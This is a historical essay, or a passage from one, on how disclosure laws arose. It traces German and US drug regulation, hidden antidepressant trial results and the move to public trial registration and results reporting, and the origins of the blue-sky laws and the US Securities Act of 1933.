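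West Germany was slower still. Its first federal medicines act dates from 16 May 1961, six months before Contergan left the market, so it cannot have been a response to the disaster. The act required firms to register medicines, but the federal health office did not examine their safety. According to Voit's *Staatshaftungsfragen Duogynon*, a legal opinion for the German health ministry, firms had a right to registration, and the later discovery of harmful effects was no ground for removing a drug from the register. An amendment of 1964 tightened the requirements and let the office refuse an entry, but the office did not conduct its own investigations. Ministry officials drafted a proposal for a real safety review in 1971, but the Bundestag was dissolved before voting on it. The government tried again in January 1975, and the resulting act of 1976 took effect on 1 January 1978.

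The German regulator BfArM's *History* calls the Contergan catastrophe pivotal for the licensing system, but the link is less direct than that suggests, because the reform came fifteen years later. European directives of 1965 and 1975 obliged member states to align their medicines laws, and the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Neuordnung des Arzneimittelrechts* (1975) names international developments among the reasons for reform.

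Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn attribute Germany's weak regulation to a government friendly to the drug industry, then the world's second largest, and to a system that left much of the oversight to the medical profession. Instead of introducing stricter rules, the government and its partners spent 21 million marks on a pregnancy study that followed 14,800 women from 1964 to 1973. The analysis excluded 59 percent of the pregnancies because it left out women who kept taking prescription medicines or had gynaecological illnesses. The study found no new harmful drug. Duogynon, a hormone preparation that doctors used as a pregnancy test, stayed on sale until 1981. Researchers had suspected since the 1960s that it caused birth defects, and several other countries had banned such tests by 1978.

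How quickly each country responded had almost nothing to do with how many children were injured. The United States already had a bill in the Senate and an agency that could draft clauses for it within weeks. West Germany had just finished a law prompted by other concerns, and its legislators had no examining agency to strengthen.

### What the law cost

The American act soon had critics. Parke-Davis, a drug company, submitted 27 pages to market a product in 1938, 430 pages for another in 1958 and about 72,000 pages for an anaesthetic in 1968. The supply of new drugs also fell. Grabowski and colleagues count 233 new chemical entities, or compounds never marketed before, in the five years to 1961 and only 76 in the five years to 1971.

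The economist Sam Peltzman tried in 1973 to estimate how much of the fall was due to the amendments. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to relate the number of new compounds to earlier changes in measures of demand, such as the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors' services. He then projected that relationship forward. Introductions after 1962 were 61 percent below the projection, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

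He also asked whether the missing drugs had been worth having. He reasoned that if firms had been fooling doctors with useless products before 1962, sales of a new drug should have dropped as doctors learned better. He found little difference between demand soon after launch and demand four years later. He estimated that the act saved consumers about $100 million a year in wasted spending, but cost them $300 to $400 million in lost drugs and information and about $50 million more in higher prices.

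The FDA replied at Senate hearings in 1973 that the decline had begun before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had held steady. Peltzman answered that the agency's judgment of importance was subjective, and that an unpublished version of its own list showed a significant shift. Senator Gaylord Nelson demanded that Peltzman name one valuable drug that Americans lacked. No list could have settled the matter, because Peltzman's case depended partly on drugs that firms had never developed.

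Grabowski and colleagues identified a more serious weakness in Peltzman's method. His model included only demand, so it attributed the effects of anything else that changed after 1962 to the law. Easy discoveries may have been running out, and thalidomide itself had frightened firms and doctors, who might have become more cautious whatever the law said. Grabowski and colleagues used Britain as a control, because British firms faced the same science and the same scare under looser rules. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70 the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. They concluded that the amendments had raised the average cost of a new drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, which was more than a third of the total increase. Their estimate relies on only two years of British figures from before 1962, but it probably understates the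 law's effect because they attributed the entire British decline to causes other than regulation.

These estimates leave out the injuries that the act may have prevented. Peltzman tried to compare the two, but he relied on guesses about how often a disaster like thalidomide would happen again. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the medicines available in Britain and the United States and judged that Britain had gained more from earlier access than it had lost through side effects. In 1974 the head of the FDA's drugs bureau withdrew the agency's earlier denials that American patients were missing out. The statute did not cause all of the delay. FDA staff told Seidman that the agency had approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972 because one official, who distrusted whatever the companies told him, had the power to block them.

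## How did hidden trial results lead to public trial registration?

After 1962, American drug makers had to prove a drug's benefits to the FDA with controlled trials, and to send the agency a plan before testing the drug on people. But they did not have to make the plan or the results public. Firms and researchers decided which trials to publish, so a doctor who relied on medical journals could form a much more favorable opinion of a drug than the officials who had approved it.

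### Trials missing from the journals

In 2008 Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had once reviewed drugs for the FDA, and several colleagues measured this gap for 12 antidepressants that the agency had approved between 1987 and 2004. Firms seeking approval had to register their trials with the FDA, so its files covered unsuccessful trials as well as successful ones. *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, a critique from the same year, gives the total as 74 trials with 12,564 patients. Turner's team looked for a journal article on each trial and compared it with the FDA's verdict.

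| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published with the same verdict | Published as if positive | Not published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A reader of all 51 published trials would have counted 48 successes, or 94 percent. The FDA had counted 38 in 74, or 51 percent. *Shortcomings of Trials Assessing Antidepressants in the Management of Irritable Bowel Syndrome*, a review, discusses Turner's figures and a related finding by de Vries and colleagues. Researchers published 96 percent of positive studies as separate articles, but published 41 percent of negative studies as part of pooled analyses, where readers could easily miss them.

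Selective publication inflated the drugs' average effect by 32 percent, according to *From case-control averages to validated subgroups*, a review of research on psychiatric biomarkers. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that the FDA's data gave an effect 10 percent smaller than the published data for fluoxetine (Prozac) and 41 percent smaller for nefazodone. Turner's team still found that every drug beat placebo, so the journals had exaggerated a real benefit.

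Companies had an obvious motive to bury failed trials, but others buried them too. *From case-control averages to validated subgroups* also cites 238 completed trials funded by a charity, the Stanley Medical Research Institute. Researchers published 86 percent of the trials with positive results and 53 percent of those with negative results.

The FDA's files were a poor substitute for publication. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* had to rely on copies requested under the Freedom of Information Act, and those copies lacked the average change in patients' symptoms for nine trials. In all nine, the drug had shown no significant advantage over placebo.

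### What a registry can and cannot do

A trial's sponsor (the company or institution responsible for it) registers the trial by posting an entry in a public database, ideally before the first patient joins. The entry describes the treatment, the design, the planned number of patients and the primary outcome, which is the main measure of whether the treatment worked. Because the sponsor writes the entry before anyone knows the result, readers can compare it with published articles to detect more easily when a trial was never published or when researchers changed the primary outcome after seeing the data.

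Registration does not reveal what a trial found. If Turner's 74 trials had been in a public registry, a careful reader could have seen that 23 were missing from the journals, but not that the FDA had not judged 22 of those positive. Results reporting requires the sponsor to post tables of outcomes and side effects by a deadline, whether or not a journal publishes the trial.

Advance registration fits the definition of pre-market disclosure because the public learns of an experiment before it begins. Results reporting comes after the experiment and sometimes after the drug is on sale. The two requirements became American law ten years apart and for different reasons.

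### The patients' registry

In 1986 the cancer researcher John Simes compared two ways of pooling trials of chemotherapy for advanced ovarian cancer. The published trials showed a statistically significant survival advantage for a combination of drugs. Trials drawn from a cancer registry, which listed them whether or not they were published, showed only a small advantage that was not statistically significant. Simes called for an international registry of all trials. Other researchers did too, but neither governments nor journals made registration compulsory.

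Patients succeeded first, though they were not trying to uncover hidden results. People with AIDS wanted to find trials that might give them early access to new treatments, and in 1988 Congress ordered a public list of AIDS trials. Cancer patients and others wanted the same service. The Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997 extended it to drug trials for all serious or life-threatening diseases. No scandal or disaster prompted the change. Sponsors had to state the trial's purpose, who could join, where it was taking place and whom to contact, but results could appear only with the sponsor's consent.

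The National Library of Medicine opened the registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in February 2000. The 1997 act set no penalty for failing to register a trial, and many companies left theirs out. When FDA staff checked cancer trials from 2002, they found that only about half of those sponsored by industry were registered. Even full compliance would have done little about selective publication, because the registry was meant to help patients find trials to join and did not require companies to report results.

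### The scandals of 2004

On 2 June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline for consumer fraud over the antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil. The suit alleged that the company had run at least five trials in children and adolescents, published only one, and withheld evidence that the drug did not work for them and might increase suicidal thoughts. A 1998 company document had recommended controlling the release of the data to limit commercial damage. The FDA had never approved Paxil for children, but doctors could still prescribe it to them, and the published trial was the main evidence they had.

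That article, on a trial known as Study 329, shows the other kind of concealment. It appeared in 2001 and concluded that the drug was safe and effective for patients aged 12 to 18. But paroxetine had failed on every outcome named in the original protocol, and the article relied on measures the researchers had added later. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reports that GlaxoSmithKline paid $3 billion in 2012 to settle civil and criminal charges, which included promoting the drug for adolescents and helping to publish a misleading article. It also reports that a 2015 reanalysis found the drug "ineffective and unsafe" for this age group.

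The journal has never retracted the article. It attached an expression of concern in September 2025, after a lawyer sued its owner and its publisher. By then other papers had cited the study 451 times, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). A judge dismissed the suit on 24 March 2026, and the journal's review was still open in April.

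GlaxoSmithKline settled New York's case in August 2004, less than three months after it began. It paid $2.5 million and agreed to post summaries of its trials online. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* later used the company's register to fill four of the nine gaps in the FDA's files.

In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members included the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet* and *JAMA*, announced that its member journals would not publish a trial unless its sponsor had registered it publicly before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials starting from July 2005, and sponsors of trials already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register them. Between May and October 2005 the number of trials in ClinicalTrials.gov rose 73 percent, from 13,153 to 22,714. Congress had not changed the law, so the increase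 was almost certainly a response to the editors. Companies wanted to publish their trials in leading journals, and the editors could enforce the rule by rejecting manuscripts.

The paroxetine suit explains why the editors acted in 2004, but trial registration was already an old idea. The *JAMA* editor Drummond Rennie, who had long argued for it, titled his commentary on the change "A Great Idea Switches From Ignored to Irresistible".

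The other drug scandal of that year came too late to influence the editors. On 30 September 2004, about three weeks after their announcement, Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx because a trial had shown that it roughly doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. The FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. That would exceed thalidomide's toll, but nobody could tell which patients would have fallen ill without the drug.

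Hidden data played a part in the Vioxx case too. A trial published in 2000 left out three heart attacks among patients taking the drug. But the FDA knew about them, and had known for years that patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than those on an older painkiller. A public results database would have made the omission easier to spot. The greater failure was that the FDA had little power to act on a danger that emerged after approval.

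### The law of 2007 and the rule of 2016

In October 2004 members of Congress introduced a bill to require registration and results reporting for most drug and device trials. It failed, and so did a second attempt in 2005, but the proposal was ready when Congress next had to pass a major drug law. That law was due by the end of September 2007, when the FDA's authority to collect the drug company fees it depended on would expire. Congress had included the 1997 registry in an earlier renewal of the same fees.

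Another drug scandal broke that May, when the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski reported that rosiglitazone (Avandia), GlaxoSmithKline's diabetes drug, was associated with a 43 percent higher risk of heart attack. Many of the trials they pooled had never appeared in a journal, but were listed in the register that the company had opened after the paroxetine suit. The finding gave supporters of the bill a current example of what compulsory reporting could reveal.

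President Bush signed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act on 27 September 2007, more than three years after New York's suit. Its main provisions on trials were:

- Sponsors had to register most trials of drugs and devices, apart from the earliest safety and feasibility studies, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient.
- They had to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers take the last measurement of the main outcome.
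- They could delay the results of trials on products that the FDA had not yet approved.
- The government could fine them up to $10,000 a day and withhold federal grants.

The registration clause was looser than the editors' rule, which required registration before the first patient enrolled. The results clause was new to federal law, and it addressed the hiding of trial results, which New York had accused GlaxoSmithKline of. The influence of Vioxx is clearer in another part of the act, which let the FDA order safety studies and label changes after approving a drug.

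The government took nine years to write the regulations that settled some details of the duty. The final rule was published in September 2016, though no new scandal had prompted it. It defined which trials the law covered and extended results reporting to products that never reached the market. In 2020 a federal court in New York held that the rule had wrongly excused sponsors from reporting the results of trials completed before January 2017 on products that the FDA approved only after the trials ended.

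### How many sponsors comply

The first trials under the 2016 rule were due to report in January 2018. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, examined how well trials were complying with the law. They downloaded the whole registry at least 15 times a month from March 2018 to September 2019, and wrote software that applied the rule's definitions to each entry. They excluded trials whose status was unclear or that had official permission to delay reporting. Of the 316,342 trials in the registry, 4,209 were due to report.

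Sponsors had posted results for 63.8 percent of these trials, and had done so on time for 40.9 percent. The on-time share had not improved since July 2018. Earlier studies had found lower figures, including 13.4 percent on time in 2015, partly because they had counted some trials that the law did not cover.

The sponsor's experience mattered most. After adjusting for other trial features, the odds of reporting were 17 times higher for sponsors with the most registered trials than for those with the fewest. Companies also did better at reporting than universities and hospitals. US government trials had the lowest on-time reporting rate of any group, 31.4 percent.

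Newer figures are better but inconsistent. The FDA (2026) found that 29.6 percent of the trials highly likely to fall under the law had no results in the registry. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026) cites an independent tracker that puts the share at 21.5 percent. The two counts differ partly because both outsiders and officials struggle to tell which trials the law covers. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that the average time to post results was longer than the one year allowed.

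A European law in force since 2022 imposes a similar duty. Till Bruckner, the founder of TranspariMED, reports on a study of the first 234 trials whose results fell due under it. As of early 2026, sponsors had reported results on time for 116 trials and late for 20, and had posted nothing substantive for the other 98.

Reporting appeared to have improved by the autumn. In *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*, Bruckner had described a law that sponsors widely ignored. In November, he reported in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (2026) that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) now publishes the share of missing results every quarter, and that the latest figure was below 10 percent. He also notes that regulators do not seem to check whether the uploaded documents contain everything the law requires, and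 that earlier research found some without basic outcome data. The EMA may therefore be counting reports that the study would have rejected.

### A duty without fines

DeVito and colleagues calculated that strict enforcement could have brought in more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019, but they found no record of a fine or any other action under the 2016 rule. The FDA told them in 2018 that it preferred "voluntary compliance". It sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than thirteen years after the law passed. By early 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight notices and no penalties. The FDA sent two more notices in October, to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

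On 30 March 2026 the FDA tried the cheaper method of sending messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers who appeared to owe results for more than 3,000 trials. TranspariMED had proposed this approach, and its founder expected it to make hundreds of results public. But Christopher Morten, a law professor at New York University, feared the effort would be "more symbolic than substantive", and Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania wanted the agency to impose fines.

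According to RAPS's *EU regulators start actively prompting trial sponsors to make results public*, TranspariMED called six European regulators' reminders to sponsors "remarkably successful", but the group campaigns for this method, so it is not neutral. A randomised experiment in economics, where registration is voluntary, was less encouraging. Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Publication Bias*, found public results for only 42 percent of 5,057 hypotheses eight to nine years after researchers had registered them. Contacting the researchers directly raised the share by 6.2 percentage points, while raising awareness alone had no significant effect. Reminders may work better when they come from a regulator that can impose fines than when they come from fellow economists.

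The same study found little sign that null results were more likely to be missing. Much non-reporting in medicine is probably also neglect, since academics gain little from writing up a trial that failed. Reminders, templates and trained staff can fix neglect, but they are less likely to sway a company with a commercial reason to stay silent. DeVito and colleagues found a hint of this problem. Companies usually reported more promptly than other sponsors, but their overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported.

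Fines might not deter such a company either. At the 2019 rate of $12,103 a day, a company that failed to report one trial for a year would owe about $4.4 million, which is small compared with the sales of a successful drug, though large for a university department. UAEM, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, found that the FDA's few formal notices had been very effective in getting recipients to comply, even though no fines followed. But the recipients were mostly small companies and individual researchers, and a large manufacturer might respond differently.

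Even without fines, the law has changed behaviour. DeVito and colleagues found that submissions rose sharply as the one-year deadline approached, which suggests that sponsors were not ignoring it. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022), Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the 2008 comparison for newer antidepressants and found that selective publication was less severe but had not ended. The editors' rule, the 2007 law and greater public attention could each have contributed to that improvement.

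The sanctions that have worked best are those that someone can apply routinely. A journal editor can reject an unregistered trial without investigating its sponsor, whereas the FDA has to examine each trial's files before it can establish that the law applies. Funders have nearly as much power as editors, because researchers have to come back for the next grant. The US National Institutes of Health has been able to withhold grants since 2007. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that public-sector sponsors in France posted results within three years for only 21 percent of trials completed in 2021, compared with 69 percent in the private sector. A French ministry has begun to cut funding to researchers who do not register and report their trials.

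## Did the 1929 crash create disclosure for securities?

In 1844, 85 years before the Wall Street crash, Britain first made companies file a prospectus, the document that invites the public to buy their shares. By 1931 every American state but one had its own law on selling securities (shares, bonds and similar investments). Forty-three months after the crash, Congress passed the Securities Act of 27 May 1933, the first general federal law of this kind. Its drafters took most of its duties from older laws.

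### Britain before 1929

In the early 1840s a House of Commons committee investigated companies that had collected people's savings and vanished. One was the West Middlesex, a bogus insurance office that sold cheap annuities and then stopped paying them. The resulting Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 required founders to register a new company and file its prospectus with a public registrar. Fraud prompted the act rather than a fall in share prices, since the last financial panic had been seven years earlier. Parliament dropped the prospectus rule in 1847.

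Parliament restored the rule in stages. After the finance house Overend, Gurney failed in 1866 and set off a panic, an act of 1867 required prospectuses to name the parties to a company's contracts. In 1889 the House of Lords ruled that directors who honestly believed a false prospectus had not committed fraud. The next year Parliament made directors compensate investors for false statements in a prospectus unless the directors had reasonable grounds for believing them.

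Britain's Companies Act of 1900 set out what a prospectus had to contain. *Prepared Statement of Paul G. Mahoney* (2015) describes this act and its 1929 successor as Parliament codifying duties that judges had already developed, mainly to make company promoters reveal conflicts of interest. Mahoney, a law professor at the University of Virginia, is otherwise a severe critic of securities regulation. The 1929 act, the main model for the American one, became law in May, five months before the crash.

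### Kansas, 1911

The first American law came from Joseph Dolley, the Kansas banking commissioner, who had been a grocer and then a small-town banker. Ress (2023), in *Blue Sky, or Buyer Beware*, recounts that an old farmer Dolley knew sold his farm and bought New Mexico land that promoters said they were about to irrigate. When the farmer went to look, he found his land high on a bare mountain. Dolley later said, "The only way to irrigate it would be from the moon." He called the law the "blue sky law" after a team of fake rainmakers who had once swindled his town.

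The Kansas law of 1911 required both disclosure and approval. A company had to file its business plan, its contracts and a detailed account of its finances, and could not sell securities until the commissioner authorised it. He could refuse an honest issue that he thought unfair to investors. Anyone who sold unregistered securities, even for a sound company, risked 90 days in jail. Don Moun Day, a Topeka promoter who sold Kansans the right to unspecified five-acre plots in New Mexico, was the first person to challenge the law in court. The Kansas courts upheld the law, the state shut down his business, and a federal court later convicted him.

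Within two years eleven states and the Canadian province of Manitoba had copied the Kansas model, and nine more states had passed narrower laws against fraud. No crash prompted these laws. The nearest one in time was the panic of 1907, and Dolley's complaint was about salesmen rather than share prices. Mahoney (2003), in *The Origins of the Blue-Sky Laws*, compared when states acted and found that the strength of progressive lobbies best explained whether a state adopted a law. The kind of law depended more on how many small banks the state had, because those banks competed with securities salesmen for people's savings. Ress doubts the progressive explanation for Kansas, where several Progressive legislators voted against Dolley's bill.

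It is unclear whether the state laws did more good than harm. Mahoney and Mei (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Blue Sky Laws on Capital Formation*, find that the laws were associated with slower growth in manufacturing capital. Ress answers the older version of this criticism with census figures showing that manufacturing capital grew 129 percent in Kansas between 1909 and 1919, compared with 116 percent in New York and 130 percent in Massachusetts, which had both rejected the Kansas approach. Three states are too few to settle the matter, and nobody knows how fast manufacturing capital in Kansas would have grown without the law.

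State officials also had little power over sellers who worked by mail from outside the state. Congress had considered that gap well before the crash. *Should the Federal Securities Act of 1933 be Modified*, by James Landis, traces the federal act to a wartime committee on new securities issues, whose work led to the Taylor Bill. The later Denison bill passed the House but died in the Senate. Landis had helped draft the 1933 act and was defending it against critics who called it hasty, so he had a reason to emphasize its earlier origins, but the earlier bills are a matter of record.

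### Forty-three months

On 24 October 1929, panic selling on the New York Stock Exchange caused losses of $9 billion in a day, and by November shares had lost some $26 billion in value, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Subcommittee on Senate Resolutions 84 and 239*. It also records that Washington did little in response and that President Hoover asked the banks to enforce their own rules.

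The Senate did not authorise an investigation until 2 March 1932, and its reason was unrelated to disclosure. Hoover had heard that "bear raiders" were driving prices down for profit, and he wanted senators to examine trading on the exchange. The committee's first witness was Richard Whitney, president of the exchange, who called it "a perfect institution", according to the SEC Historical Society's *431 Days*. For eleven months banks refused to hand over records and witnesses dodged questions. The Levin Center's *Ferdinand Pecora and the 1929 Stock Market Crash* (2025) adds that the hearings drew almost no public attention.

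The Depression exposed frauds that the boom had hidden. Ten days after the Senate vote, the Swedish financier Ivar Kreuger shot himself in Paris. His companies controlled match monopolies in many countries and had sold large amounts of bonds and shares to Americans. Accountants then found that he had invented assets and forged Italian government bonds. Samuel Insull's utility companies in Chicago collapsed the month after Kreuger's death. Congress passed no securities law that year in response to either case.

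In January 1933 the committee hired Ferdinand Pecora, a former New York prosecutor, at first only to write its final report. He instead subpoenaed the banks' internal documents and began with the National City Bank, the country's second largest. Its chairman, Charles Mitchell, admitted that he had sold shares to a relative at a loss to avoid income tax. He also admitted that the bank had raised $50 million by selling stock and had passed the money to its securities affiliate without telling the buyers. The affiliate was to invest it in the Cuban sugar industry, which had defaulted on loans from the bank. Newspapers carried the hearings on their front pages, and Mitchell offered to resign.

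The American Prospect (2026) credits these few weeks before the new Congress met on 4 March with changing the public's view of finance and making the reforms that followed more radical. But Landis described the hearings on the bill as "wholly devoid of any sensationalism" and its passage as calm. He was writing in May 1934, when he wanted to cool a quarrel between the public and the bankers, so he may have played down the anger. Both accounts can be right, because a scandal can put a bill on the agenda without dominating the work on its text.

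Franklin Roosevelt took office on 4 March 1933 and on 29 March asked Congress for a securities law. In his *Message to Congress on Federal Supervision of Investment Securities* (1933), he blamed the public's losses on dishonest selling, which state laws had failed to stop, and did not mention the crash. Huston Thompson, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote the first bill. Representative Sam Rayburn wanted a better one, and in April Landis and two young lawyers, Benjamin Cohen and Thomas Corcoran, wrote it. A House subcommittee then spent about five weeks on the details. Roosevelt signed the act 59 days after his message.

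The long delay suggests that the crash did not produce the law by itself. After the sulfanilamide deaths, Congress could add a clause to a bill that the Senate had already passed. In October 1929 no federal securities bill was close to passing, and the administration preferred that Wall Street reform itself. The law passed only after a new president took office and evidence emerged that sellers had concealed information. But the crash probably did contribute. It ruined the investors who wrote to the committee, and the slump that followed lost Hoover the election. Years of losses also weakened the case for leaving the market alone, which fits Banner's finding in *What Causes New Securities Regulation* that most but not all new securities law follows a crash.

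The crash influenced when the act passed more than what it contained. Seven months after its passage, Douglas and Bates (1933) wrote in *The Federal Securities Act of 1933* that it would have controlled few of the transactions the Senate had investigated, and that nothing in it would restrain the public's "speculative craze". The Cuban sugar episode supports their view. The act required issuers to state how they would use the money they raised, but it exempted securities issued by national banks, so National City could have sold the same stock without filing anything. The act arguably did more to address frauds like Kreuger's, since it required accounts certified by an independent accountant.

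### How the act worked

The U.S. Congress' *Securities Act of 1933* (1933) made it illegal to sell a security across state lines or by mail unless a registration statement for it was in effect. The issuer filed the statement with the FTC, whose role passed to the new Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934. The company's chief executive and financial officers and a majority of its directors had to sign it. For an ordinary company, a schedule listed 32 items to supply, including:

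- the nature of the business and the rights attached to each class of share;
- everyone who owned more than 10 percent of any class of stock;
- the purposes for which the company wanted the money, in detail;
- any officer's or director's pay above $25,000 a year;
- the commissions paid to underwriters, the banks that buy a new issue in order to resell it;
- important contracts outside the ordinary course of business;
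- a balance sheet, and profit and loss figures for three years.

A registration statement took effect on the twentieth day after filing. As under the 1938 drug act, the seller could go ahead if the government did not object, but the grounds for objecting were much narrower. The commission could hold up a statement that was incomplete or inaccurate on its face. If it later found a statement false or misleading, it could issue a stop order, which suspended sales until the issuer corrected the document.

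Anyone could read the registration statement, whereas the 1938 act kept a drug maker's file secret. Buyers also had to receive a prospectus that repeated most of the statement. The securities act made it a crime to tell a buyer that registration meant the commission had approved a security.

If the statement contained a falsehood, a buyer could sue the issuer, everyone who signed it, all the directors, the underwriters, and any accountant or engineer who had certified part of it. The buyer did not have to prove that he had read the statement or that the falsehood had caused his loss. Everyone except the issuer could escape liability by proving that they had investigated with reasonable care and believed the statement. To show how harsh this could be, Landis described a bond worth 90 that looked worth 100 because of a careless error. If the price then fell to 30 for unrelated reasons, a buyer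 who had paid 100 and sold at 30 would recover 70. Landis defended the result as a deterrent, arguing that fear of ordinary fraud suits had not made sellers honest. Congress softened the rule in 1934 by letting defendants show that other causes had produced the loss.

The duty to disclose was severe but limited. An omission created liability only if the schedule asked for the fact or if leaving it out made another statement misleading. Landis gave the example of directors who know of a rival manufacturing process, reasonably judge the danger slight and do not mention it. If the process later ruins the company, they owe nothing, because no item on the form asked about competitors.

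### Disclosure instead of approval

In his message, Roosevelt ruled out any federal action that people might take as a guarantee that a security was sound. The government would insist on "full publicity" and add "let the seller also beware" to the old rule of "let the buyer beware". Thompson's bill, however, let the FTC revoke a registration for "unsound business principles", according to Time's *National Affairs*. This would have required officials to judge the business, and the final act left it out.

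Douglas and Bates gave the economic reason for leaving it out. Inventions, competition and recessions ruin many honest companies, and no official can tell in advance which ones. They also thought investors would get "small comfort" from balance sheets. They expected the information to help indirectly, because professional analysts' trading would make prices more accurate and promoters would be reluctant to do things they would have to describe in public.

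Congress thus chose a weaker control than the one Kansas had adopted in 1911 without a crash to prompt it. Congress also left the state laws in force, so Kansas could still refuse an issuer that had met the federal requirements.

### What the drafters took from England

Time reported that Thompson's bill followed the British Companies Act closely, and the later draft still borrowed much from it. Douglas and Bates noted that the clause letting one defendant recover a share of the damages from the others came "almost bodily" from the English statute. The phrase "dates of and parties to", used for contracts, is also English. The House committee defended the liability sections by pointing out that similar rules had not troubled "conservative England".

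| Subject | British Companies Act 1929 | Securities Act 1933 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filing before sale | Prospectus lodged with the registrar by the day of publication | Registration statement filed 20 days before sale |
| Official check | No review of whether the contents were true | Commission could demand corrections and stop sales |
| Conflicts of interest | Promoters' and directors' interests, commissions | Similar, with more detail on pay and underwriting |
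| Who could sue | People who subscribed on the faith of the prospectus | Any buyer, without proof of having read anything |
| Defence for directors | Reasonable grounds for belief | Reasonable investigation as well as reasonable grounds |

The American act's main additions were the waiting period and the commission's power to stop a sale, which made it more than a filing requirement enforced through lawsuits.

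### Half of fifty billion dollars

The usual public-interest case for the act rests on a single claim, that Americans bought some $50 billion of new securities in the years before the crash and half proved worthless. Treasury & Risk (2024) repeats it, and the House committee made the same claim in its report on the bill.

The figure came from a Commerce Department expert who, in Time's account, told the House hearings that half of the $50 billion of securities sold over the previous 13 years was "undesirable or worthless". The report left out "undesirable". The expert was also speaking in the spring of 1933, near the bottom of the worst depression in American history, when many honest companies had failed. The figure therefore measures all of investors' losses, including those that had nothing to do with sellers hiding information.

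Landis had better evidence of concealment, though less of it. He wrote that companies had hurried out issues before the act took effect, with little change from the old methods. Some registrants, including firms that Wall Street considered respectable, revealed unpleasant facts only after the commission threatened a stop order.

### Did disclosure help investors?

In 1964 the economist George Stigler made what ProMarket calls the first serious critique of compulsory disclosure. He compared new share issues from the 1920s with issues from after the Second World War, measuring each against the market over the following years. Buyers did about as badly in both periods. Returns varied less after the 1933 act, which his critics Irwin Friend and Edward Herman took as a benefit. Stigler thought the drop in variation meant only that risky companies, honest or not, no longer came to market.

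In 1973 George Benston, an accounting scholar and economist, tested the effect of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which required companies listed on exchanges to publish regular audited accounts. The 1933 act had covered only new issues. Many large companies had published their sales figures before the law required it, and others had not. If investors had lacked useful information, the law should have moved the share prices of the companies that had not published, but Benston found no measurable effect. He had already dismissed the idea that disclosure was inadequate before the acts as "folklore", as quoted in *In Defense of a Federally Mandated Disclosure System*, an article that defends the 1933 act by examining older prospectuses.

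An SEC commissioner answered Benston in September 1973 with a speech on the other side of the question (Sommer (1973), in *Required Disclosure in the Stock Market*). Benston's test has two weaknesses. It relies on sales figures, and a firm that withheld those might still have published its profits. It also measures only the effect of new figures, while the law may have worked by making the existing ones more trustworthy.

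Binz and Graham examined that second possibility by comparing how strongly investors responded to companies' earnings reports before and after the 1934 act. Earnings became more informative after the act, especially for companies that had previously withheld information and those subject to stronger enforcement. This undercuts Benston's conclusion that the required filings were superfluous, though it does not contradict his result about price levels. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen studied the 1964 extension of the reporting duty to large companies traded outside the exchanges. Shares in the companies it affected most did better than those of comparable firms, so investors seem to have valued the information.

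None of these later results directly tests the act of 1933. For new issues, Stigler's comparison is still the closest to a direct test, but it is a poor experiment because a depression and a war separate the two periods it compares.

### Who gained from the act

Mahoney's case against the act begins with the claim that officials try to avoid blame for a crash by attributing it to misconduct in the market and proposing new rules. Because extreme events rarely come twice in a row, almost any rule will then appear to have worked. Leading firms, in this account, act ashamed in public and accept the new rules, but quietly shape them to burden their competitors.

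Mahoney applies this account to the investment banks. Before the 1920s, houses such as J.P. Morgan bought new issues wholesale and strictly controlled the brokers who resold them. Newer firms, including National City's affiliate, sold faster and let brokers cut prices, and by 1928 they had overtaken the old houses. The 1933 act then banned most publicity about an issue before filing and all selling before the effective date, so nobody could take orders until the managing bank was ready. In an extract from his 2001 article, posted on the University of Virginia School of Law's website, Mahoney calls the act "equally a secrecy statute". He estimates that the act raised the market share of the top five investment banks by 12 percent.

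The act's text plainly contains the secrecy provisions. Mahoney thinks the most useful part of the act was its requirement to disclose commissions and insiders' interests, and that Congress should have stopped there. His claim that major securities reforms "always" follow a crash fits his other examples less well, since the British act of 1929 and the Kansas law did not follow one.

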